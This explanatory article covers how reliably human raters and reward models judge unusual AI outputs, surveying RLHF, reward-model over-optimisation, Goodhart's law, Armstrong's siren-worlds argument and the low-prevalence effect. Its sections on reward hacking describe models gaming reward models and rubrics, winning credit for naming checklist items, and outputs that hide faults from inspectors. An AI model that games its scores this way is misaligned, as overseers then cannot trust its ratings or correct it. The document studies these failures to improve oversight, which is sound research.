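# How reliably human raters judge rare, extreme and superhuman AI outputs

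## What raters do, and what counts as a rare, extreme or superhuman output

Human raters score, compare or approve the outputs of AI models. Developers pay them to help train models and to help check whether the finished models behave well. Both uses assume that a careful person who reads two answers can usually tell which is better. This is roughly true for everyday answers. It is much less certain when an answer is rare (of a kind the rater has almost never seen), extreme (far better or far more harmful than usual) or superhuman (beyond what any person could have written). These cases matter more as models improve, because more of their outputs then fall outside raters' experience.

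### From one comparison to a trained model

The best-known way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI applied it to a small task, summarising Reddit posts, and documents the raters' part in unusual detail.

A rater in that project first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The rater then compared two summaries of the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. This was far too few to train on directly, because the reinforcement learning ran for a million episodes, each with a newly written summary that needed a score.

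A reward model supplies those scores. It is a model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, its prediction of how well raters would like the summary. To fit it, the researchers used a rule known as the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a 3-point lead for A gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Each comparison adds a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the actual choice. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected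 one.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 are equivalent to 2 and 1. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. If raters pick A over B 99 times in 100, the implied gap is 4.6; at 999 times in 1,000, it is 6.9. If they pick A every time, the choices alone put no upper limit on the gap. A brilliant answer that always beats poor ones could therefore have a score almost anywhere above theirs. To place it, raters have to compare it with other brilliant answers, which is harder.

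In the last step the reward model trains the policy, the field's name for the model that writes the outputs. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The score also carries a deduction for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r - β × log(p_new/p_start)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability the policy now gives the summary, and p_start is its probability under the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. If training has made a summary 22,000 times more likely, the logarithm is about 10 and the penalty lowers the summary's reward by half a point. The penalty stops the policy from writing the same sort of thing every time. It also keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was fitted on, because its scores for very different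 outputs are extrapolations. When the researchers weakened the penalty far enough, the predicted scores kept rising while raters liked the summaries less and less. This was an early sign that errors among top-scored outputs matter more than errors elsewhere.

### Rare, extreme and superhuman outputs

Most outputs a rater sees are typical. They are familiar in kind and middling in quality, and the rater could have written them and can check them. An output can differ from these in three separate ways, and it helps to have an example of each that doesn't involve the other two.

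An output is rare, whatever its quality, if a rater seldom sees others of its kind. In the Reddit training set, 63,324 posts came from a forum on relationships and 114 from one on cooking, so summaries of cooking posts were rare for those raters, though presumably no harder to judge. An example of a rare harm would be a model that explains fractions correctly to a schoolchild and then calls the child stupid in its last line. Few raters will ever have seen this, and the harm is mild. All of them would object if they saw it, but a rater on the four-hundredth maths explanation of the week may no longer be reading to the end.

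An extreme output lies at the far end of the scale of quality or harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to tighten a job application letter, and it does so as well as the best professional editor could. Replies that good are uncommon, but the output is not rare in the sense used here, because rarity depends on the kind of output and many people ask chatbots to edit such letters. It is not superhuman either, because the editor could have written it. The difficulty in judging extreme outputs lies in the rating scale. Stiennon and colleagues had raters give summaries an overall score from 1 to 7. Although the raters had a high bar for a 7, they gave it to 45% of the summaries from the larger of the trained models, against 23% of the human-written ones. A score of 7 therefore cannot distinguish a very good summary from a superb one.

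A superhuman output is one that the rater, or any person, could not have produced and may be unable to check directly. The task can be routine, such as adding up a sales ledger with a billion entries, which would take a person about 32 years at one entry a second without stopping. A second program can recompute the model's total, so a rater may still be able to judge an output that no person could produce. The worrying cases are those where no such check exists. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes the concern that standard training methods rely on people being able to more or less evaluate what a model does, and that the model's ability may at some point pass theirs.

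The point at which raters can no longer check an output depends on their expertise. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies a release), Anthropic lists "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch" among the model's weaknesses in biology. A specialist can still find those mistakes, but a lay rater can no longer check the same answers.

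The outputs that worry safety researchers most can be rare, extreme and superhuman at once. A workable design for a new pathogen would be seldom seen, near the limit of harm and possibly beyond the abilities of any available expert. If raters misjudged it, it would not be clear from the error alone why they had done so, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Practice on more examples may help a rater who was not expecting such a design, but it will do little for one who lacks the necessary knowledge of virology.

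### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is the share of comparisons in which two raters choose the same output. Accuracy is the share in which a rater chooses the better output. Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, meaning a correct verdict that does not depend on the rater being tested. Published papers usually report agreement because it is easy to collect and does not require ground truth.

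If we make the strong assumption that raters make their mistakes independently, we can convert between their accuracy and their agreement rate. Two raters who are each right 83% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of comparisons. So 72% agreement is compatible with fairly good raters. But two raters who are each right only 17% of the time agree just as often, and raters who share a misconception can always agree and always be wrong.

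Raters may share a misconception, as they did in an earlier OpenAI project that Stiennon and colleagues built on. Its raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so training produced such summaries. The raters thought these were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters paid training, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and by dismissing the weakest performers. They also defined good summaries as those they would judge good themselves, so their figure for agreement between raters and researchers is their closest measure of accuracy.

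More recent figures come from *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people chose between chatbot answers that drew on memories of a user.

| Who was compared | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, Reddit summaries | 72% | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (historical) |
| Two researchers, Reddit summaries | 73% | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (historical) |
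| Rater and researcher, Reddit summaries | 77% | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (historical) |
| Two raters, 300 samples | nearly 80% | *TaP*, 2025 |
| Two AI models, the same 300 samples | over 90% | *TaP*, 2025 |
| The same rater, three days later | 68% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 |

Human agreement rates mostly fall between two thirds and four fifths, but they don't all measure the same thing. They depend heavily on which pairs the raters see. In the Reddit project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on two samples from the same trained model, to about 85%, for the best raters on pairs of clearly unequal quality. A dataset with many easy pairs will look more reliable than one with few. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that many disagreements arose because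 one person noticed something the other missed, but the researchers may also have persuaded each other.

The most worrying figure in the table is the 68% rate at which raters repeated their own choices, since a rater who doesn't repeat their own choice is unlikely to match someone else's. It is based on only ten people and 75 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The breakdown is plausible, though, because raters repeated more of the choices they had first called "much better" (73.9%) than of those they had called "slightly better" (58.6%). The AI models agree with each other more than 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judge well, because models that learnt from similar text may make the same mistakes.

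Collecting more judgements per item reduces the effect of careless, independent errors. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The independence arithmetic above would predict about 78%, so most of the raters' disagreement in that project looks like ordinary noise. But the figures would be the same if raters and researchers shared a blind spot. The team usually collected only one judgement per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

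Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work that traces such disagreement to ambiguous wording, differing interpretations and differing values, and questions of taste may have no ground truth. Consistent ratings can also mislead. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give stable ratings that don't measure helpfulness as intended. They think ratings are soundest where one response is clearly better, and weakest on questions of value. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on who is in the pool, though without ground truth this result can't establish that the new verdicts are right.

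Overall agreement rates barely measure how well raters judge unusual outputs. If ten of 10,000 comparisons involve some rare fault, raters could get all ten wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Raters with an overall rate of 75% or even 95% could therefore still miss every one of the ten, so statistical checks on raters have to target such cases deliberately.

### Where people still judge in 2026

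People now do a smaller share of the scoring than in the classic pipeline. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two newer sources of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer against a known solution, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes such verifiable rewards as standard in those fields. For open-ended work, developers increasingly have another AI model score each output against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and human-style preferences the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checking is impossible.

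Developers still use human preferences to train the largest models. Google's summary of training data for Gemini (2026) lists human-preference data among the material used after the initial training. Anthropic pays crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions experienced professionals who created examples of real knowledge work, without giving a number.

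The market for raters has moved towards specialists. The recruiting company Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and has them grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that by October 2026 recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour for such work. Specialists also judge the most dangerous outputs. In Anthropic's tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, panels that include domain experts probe the model and use standard rubrics to score how much it would help an attacker.

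In other work, human judgement enters indirectly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure in which people verify a core set of preferences and then guide an AI model that labels more. The combination matched the verified labels better than people or AI alone. Those labels also came from people, so the result only shows closeness to careful human judgement. People also choose the AI grader. *Judging the Judges* compared five graders and found that switching between them substantially changed the quality of the trained model.

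*Rubricon* (2026) takes the delegation further. It trained a model on 1,204 health questions with machine-generated rubrics, then tested it on 500 more with rubrics written by experts. An AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did the scoring in both training and the final test, so the experts exercised their judgement when writing the rubrics and did not grade the answers. A rater who compares two finished answers can react to something nobody expected, such as the insult at the end of the lesson on fractions. The author of a rubric has to anticipate it, because a grader that keeps to the list will give the lesson full marks if no criterion covers the insult.

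## Why rating errors matter most among the highest-scored outputs

Developers select for high scores, whether they pick the best of many outputs or train a model towards higher ratings. An output can score highly because it is good or because the rater overestimated it. The more outputs there are to choose from, the larger the overestimate of the top-scoring one tends to be.

### What selection does to noisy ratings

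Suppose the true quality of a model's responses follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rater's error follows the same distribution, independently of quality, and the rating is the sum of the two. Two random responses differ in true quality by 1.13 on average, and the rater ranks a pair with that gap correctly about 79% of the time. With a gap of only 0.2, the rater is correct about 56% of the time, little better than chance.

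This rater picks the better response of a random pair 75% of the time. Two such raters would agree on 67% of pairs, which is within the usual range for human raters.

When the rater picks the top-rated of 1,000 responses, the winner's rating averages about 4.6, but its true quality averages only about 2.3. Error makes up the other half on average, because quality and error vary equally. The response with the highest true quality averages about 3.2, so the rater's pick falls short of it by almost one standard deviation. The best and second-best responses differ in true quality by only about 0.3 on average, and the rater ranks those two correctly only about 58% of the time.

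| Responses to choose from | Winner's average rating | Winner's average true quality | Average quality of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

This effect is known as the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, quoted in the explainer *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

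Someone who knows how noisy the ratings are can correct for the curse. In the example, halving every rating gives an unbiased forecast of quality, but the order doesn't change, so the same response still ranks first. Choosing a better response requires more accurate ratings. If the developer averages the ratings of four raters with independent errors, the top-rated of 1,000 responses has a true quality of about 2.9 instead of 2.3. Averaging does not reduce errors that all four raters share.

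### When more selection makes outputs worse

In the table, true quality keeps rising as the top-scored output is picked from a larger set. This kind of noise reduces the gain from selection but never reverses it. In real training, however, quality can fall.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they weakened the drift penalty. Light training improved the summaries, but under the heaviest training an early reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with raters' preferences. The project's later reward models matched raters' preferences on only 62% of pairs when both summaries came from trained models. They were also biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

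Human labels were too expensive for a detailed study, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised against them, and checked the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, along curves that fitted two formulas:

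Picking the best of n answers: R = d(a - b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a - b × log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The divergence is the average of log(p_new/p_start) over the new model's outputs, and the drift penalty uses the same log ratio. The coefficient a sets the early gain and b sets the later damage. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it to results from choosing among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

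Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learnt almost nothing. The drift penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Because the gold model replaced human raters, these curves show how a reward model departs from the gold model it was trained to imitate. They leave out the raters' own mistakes, and Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

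They explain the curves with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant divides the law into four types. The worked example above is regressional Goodhart, in which the score is true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are both normal and average 0, the expected quality of an output is:

expected quality = score × variance of quality/(variance of quality + variance of error)

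With equal variances, a score of 4.6 implies an expected quality of 2.3. Under this formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so ordinary noise cannot explain a fall in quality as scores rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which the link between score and quality that holds for familiar outputs breaks down for unusual ones. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and then give its highest scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

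In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart covers models that manipulate the score, including those that learn to exploit human weaknesses. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

Extra ratings of the same outputs average out noise, but an extremal error persists until someone judges outputs from the region where the score is wrong, and by definition the training data contain few of those. Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs perfectly, so selection is unaffected. The harm depends on whether errors favour the outputs that optimisation reaches.

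### The siren worlds argument

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took this reasoning to its limit in his "siren worlds" argument. He imagined an evil but confined superintelligence that designs possible futures for people to inspect and bring about if they approve. The AI would do best to offer a siren world, which looks irresistible under inspection but hides terrible suffering in parts too complex to check. Armstrong then argued that if such a world is possible, an exhaustive search for the world that inspectors like most can find it even if no one designed it.

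Armstrong argued that the highest-scoring world need not hide anything terrible. It could be a "marketing world", where all resources go into impressing the inspectors. In a good world, some resources must go into making it good, so it tends to lose when worlds are judged on appearances. This was his answer to the objection that good worlds should outnumber "siren" worlds, which look good but conceal horrors, because concealment takes effort. Adding tests doesn't remove the problem, because the search then favours whatever does best on the longer list.

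He recommended searching less hard, for instance by picking at random among acceptable options. This could work for AI outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that one output in 100 is acceptable and one in a million is a siren that raters score above everything else. A randomly chosen acceptable output would then be a siren about one time in 10,000. The top-rated of 1,000 outputs would be a siren about one time in 1,000, and the top-rated of ten million would almost always be one.

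Armstrong acknowledged that a gentler search also misses most of the excellent options. Accepting options that look less good doesn't make them better in other respects. The argument shows that sirens can exist and that hard searches favour them, but not how common they are. That presumably depends on how much the rater can check. A lesson on fractions has few places where a rater could miss a fault, while a superhuman design for a power grid may have many.

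Mild cases occur in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step mathematical answer that was wrong, yet a reward model placed it at the 99.8th percentile of the responses it scored.

### When a few errors are enormous

The drift penalty is the standard protection against such outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when it can work. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and their answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. Financial returns are an example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

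If errors make the scores heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. It does this by moving a little probability onto outputs with huge errors and leaving nearly all other outputs unchanged. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that raises this to once in 1,000 gains at least 1 point of average score, at a divergence of about 0.013. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same change would require a divergence of about 500. In the heavy-tailed case, the penalty for divergence is negligible, and true quality barely changes because 999 outputs in 1,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

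They also prove a reassuring result. As the penalty weakens, the best policy's true quality rises without limit, provided that:

- quality and error are both light-tailed
- error is independent of quality
- quality has no upper bound and the scores have a continuous distribution.

The assumption that rating errors are independent of true quality is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which raters make errors only on middling outputs, those with true quality between -1 and 1, and score everything else perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality within that range and have a standard deviation of 2. Almost all outputs with extremely high scores are then overrated middling ones, whose true quality is never above 1. Selecting only the highest-scored outputs would therefore return mostly middling work, even though the raters are unbiased and score excellent work perfectly.

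To test whether errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in practice, the researchers used an open reward model to score 16,000 chatbot responses. The scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with extremely high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of outputs would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light-tailed errors, although sampling reveals little about the far tail, and the test measured scores rather than the errors themselves.

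Given this finding, light-tailed, independent errors should not have produced the falling curves of 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality were not independent. The theorem proves that catastrophic policies exist, but it is uncertain whether training would find them. A bounded score, such as a rating from 1 to 7, rules out these policies but makes very good and superb outputs look the same.

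### "Chasing the Tail"

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which part of the quality scale a reward model most needs to get right. Their starting point is a known result about training with a drift penalty. The best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to:

p_start × exp(r/β)

Here r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential makes high scores count for far more than low ones. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an output that scores 1 gets 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0. Training then gives the top-scored tenth of the starting model's outputs 63% of the probability and the bottom half 0.7%.

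Lowering β can make a rare fault common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a model with two ordinary outputs, at 49% each, and a poor one at 2% that has the highest score. If the poor output scores 0.1 higher than the better ordinary one, it is about a ninth as likely as that output at β = 0.1, but six times as likely at β = 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives the average true quality after training as:

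∫ g(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) - 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

where g(u) is the true quality of an output that scores u. The theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the starting model's outputs, which amounts to measuring quality as a percentile. It also assumes that the score depends on true quality alone and has the same even spread. Errors can therefore only reshuffle the order. Under these assumptions every reshuffling produces the same divergence, so different errors are easy to compare. The table applies the formula to reward models that rank part of the scale exactly backwards. Without training, the average would be 0.50.

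| Part of the scale ranked backwards | Average quality, β = 0.1 | Average quality, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst half | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best half | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Best tenth | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| All but the best 40% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All but the best tenth | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Reversing a reward model's ranking of the best half of outputs removes most or nearly all of the gain, whereas reversing its ranking of the worst half has almost no effect. A model that ranks only the best 40% correctly is nearly as good as a perfect one. Ranking only the best 10% correctly works nearly as well, but only under strong optimisation. The damage from reversing the best 10% looks modest partly because the percentile scale always places superb outputs close to very good ones.

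The theorem shows where misranking does the most harm, but it does not cover every kind of scoring error. It assumes that the score depends only on quality, so two equally good outputs always score the same. This excludes random noise and any preference for longer outputs.

Training a reward model to judge top-scoring outputs requires examples of them, which the starting model rarely produces. Stronger models can supply them, but the reward model may then learn to recognise those models' style. In a health test, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from the policy being trained and another on answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The policy trained with the Gemini-based reward model did worse, winning 22.4% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, compared with 26.8% for the other.

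Their alternative is a rubric for each prompt, since a list of criteria can ignore style. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes a first version from the prompt alone and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A refinement loop follows:

1. Score a pool of strong answers with the current rubric.
2. Take the two highest-scoring answers.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them, and revise the rubric to capture the difference.
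4. Repeat with the revised rubric.

In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for mentioning other nerves at risk. One answer met both and scored 25 out of 27, while the other met neither and scored 22.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how often the rubrics picked the same answer as a reference judge, which was again GPT-4.1 rather than a person. They used pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the high-reward region and pairs from its less capable base version for the low-reward region.

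| Rubric | Agreement, high-reward region | Agreement, low-reward region |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four pairs of great, diverse answers | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The researchers counted ties as wrong, and a short rubric often gives two strong answers the same score, so the figures below 50% don't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing. The initial rubric was still much less useful for strong answers than for weak ones, and great examples helped more than good ones among the strongest answers.

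The gains carried over to training. In health, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons against Qwen3-8B with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with the great and diverse ones, and the decline from over-optimisation began later. The diverse rubrics produced the better model despite slightly lower agreement at the top, so accuracy there doesn't fully explain the gains. The same model wrote the rubrics and acted as judge, which isolated the effect of the examples but means the agreement figures can't show whether people would approve. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics curated by experts, rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which provides some outside support.

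Later work found weaknesses in rubrics themselves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something and only 8.6% for leaving something out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics lowered the appropriateness of medical answers by 28.9 points but raised it by 16.0 on writing tasks. The medical answers became less appropriate partly because a model could earn credit for naming a checklist item without analysing it.

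### Accuracy on the outputs that training produces

Developers usually test reward models on fixed sets of comparisons. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best ones agree with the labels on 94% of RewardBench, a standard test, and on 84% of its harder successor. But these models also give different scores to equally good answers, and training then optimizes for score differences that don't reflect quality. This should matter more as a model improves and more of its answers are about equally good.

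A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can also be a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy. In experiments for *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved the policy. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted improvement much better. Tracking the reward on the outputs of the policy being trained is the most direct check, and recent results differ widely.

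*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model earns reward for giving its own most common answer, with no outside check. In one run, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model on 84 held-out questions and found that the share it answered correctly fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, as its reward rose. The model's divergence from its starting point was still below 0.01, so staying close to the starting model did not prevent the drop.

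The decline is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model with an AI grader and compared the grader's rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 outputs. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign of reward hacking. However, that is a short run, since *Checking the Checkers* reports that rewards without an outside check can take about 1,000 steps to collapse.

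More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, liken training to the selection problem at the start of this section, a choice among normal draws guided by noisy preferences. They prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if every response is relevant and the divergence is no constraint, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about 37%. In their experiments the best achievable gain followed the predicted pattern closely, although a large reward model again took the place of people.

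The bound applies when researchers choose the pairs without knowing which responses are good. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much better researchers could do by choosing new pairs based on earlier answers. One result in *Checking the Checkers* suggests that the choice can matter a great deal. Correct labels for 20% of the problems in a training set prevented a collapse when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked the problems at random.

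## How rarity changes what raters notice

A rater may flag an output when harmful outputs are common and pass the same output when they are rare. Psychologists know this mainly from studying people who search scans for tumours or luggage for weapons, where nearly every item is harmless. Harmful answers are similarly rare for raters who check a good chatbot.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Overall accuracy depends on both a rater's sensitivity and their criterion, which signal detection theory measures separately. Sensitivity is how well the rater can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before flagging an output. The theory assumes that every output gives the rater an impression of harm, weak or strong. It also assumes that the strengths of these impressions follow one bell curve for harmless outputs and another with a higher average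 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, written c, is the strength of impression at which the rater starts to flag, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

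d' = z(hit rate) - z(false alarm rate)

c = -(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))/2

The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that the rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the rater flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A rater with a positive c leans towards passing outputs, and one with a negative c leans towards flagging them.

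Suppose a rater with a sensitivity of 2 reads 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful.

| Criterion | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 84 | 1,570 | 5% | 84% |
| 1 (strict) | 50 | 225 | 18% | 97% |
| 2.3 (very strict) | 10 | 5 | 67% | 99% |

The rater is equally good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones in every row. With the neutral criterion, 19 in 20 flags are false alarms because there are 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one. If half the outputs were harmful, 84% of the same rater's flags would be correct under the same criterion.

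Overall accuracy is a bad target here. It is highest in the bottom row, where the rater lets 90 harmful outputs through. The best criterion depends on how bad each kind of error is:

c = log((1 - p)/(k × p))/d'

Here p is the prevalence, and k is how many times as bad it is to pass a harmful output as to flag a harmless one. If the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion is 2.3. A developer who pays raters for overall accuracy counts the errors equally, and so rewards raters for flagging almost nothing. The strict criterion of 1 is best when k is about 13, and the neutral criterion is best when k is 99.

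### The low-prevalence effect

When targets become rare, people flag fewer items and miss a larger share of the targets that remain. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In laboratory searches, rarity alone can raise the share of targets that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched images for targets that appeared in 40% to 60% of images in one condition and 1% to 30% in the other, usually between 2% and 5%. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations, which is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower, but that difference could be due to chance. These figures are in standard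 deviations across people, so they can't be used directly in the formulas above.

In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, tried to pick out blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. The fitted model implies that when participants learnt after every image whether they had been right, c rose by about 0.6 for novices and 0.3 for professionals. In the example of 10,000 outputs, a rise in c from 0 to 0.6 would cut the number of harmful outputs caught from 84 to 66, and the number of false alarms from 1,570 to about 540.

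The professionals in that experiment were better at the task and shifted less, but they still shifted. Across all the publications, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. They also found signs of publication bias, since smaller studies reported larger shifts, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. The true average shift is therefore probably smaller than 1.80. Its direction seems much more certain, because the range in which they estimate future studies should fall is entirely on the "absent" side.

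People searching for a rare target can miss it by giving up too early, or by looking straight at it and deciding that it doesn't count. If a maths lesson ends with an insult, for example, a rater might skip the last line, or read it and take the insult for a joke. Making raters read to the end helps only with the first kind of error.

### When a category widens instead

In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported an effect in the opposite direction, which they named prevalence-induced concept change. They showed people dots one at a time, in colours ranging from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. People got no feedback, and as that share fell they began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people judged more of the ambiguous ones to be threatening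 or unethical.

Feedback helps determine whether raters miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. A rater who answers "harmless" nearly every time, and learns each time that this was correct, can conclude that harm is rare. Without feedback, a rater giving the same answers can't tell whether harm is rare or they are being too lenient, and will flag more if they suspect they are too lenient.

Feedback also shows people which mistakes they are making. In the example, a rater with a neutral criterion makes 1,570 false alarms and 16 false acceptances, so 99% of the corrections are for flagging harmless outputs. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance the two kinds of error. If this rater did so, they would make about 68 of each and catch only 32 of the 100 harmful outputs.

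The synthesis by Caruso and colleagues fits this account. The shift towards "absent" was 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments with feedback after every image than in those with no feedback, though the interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86).

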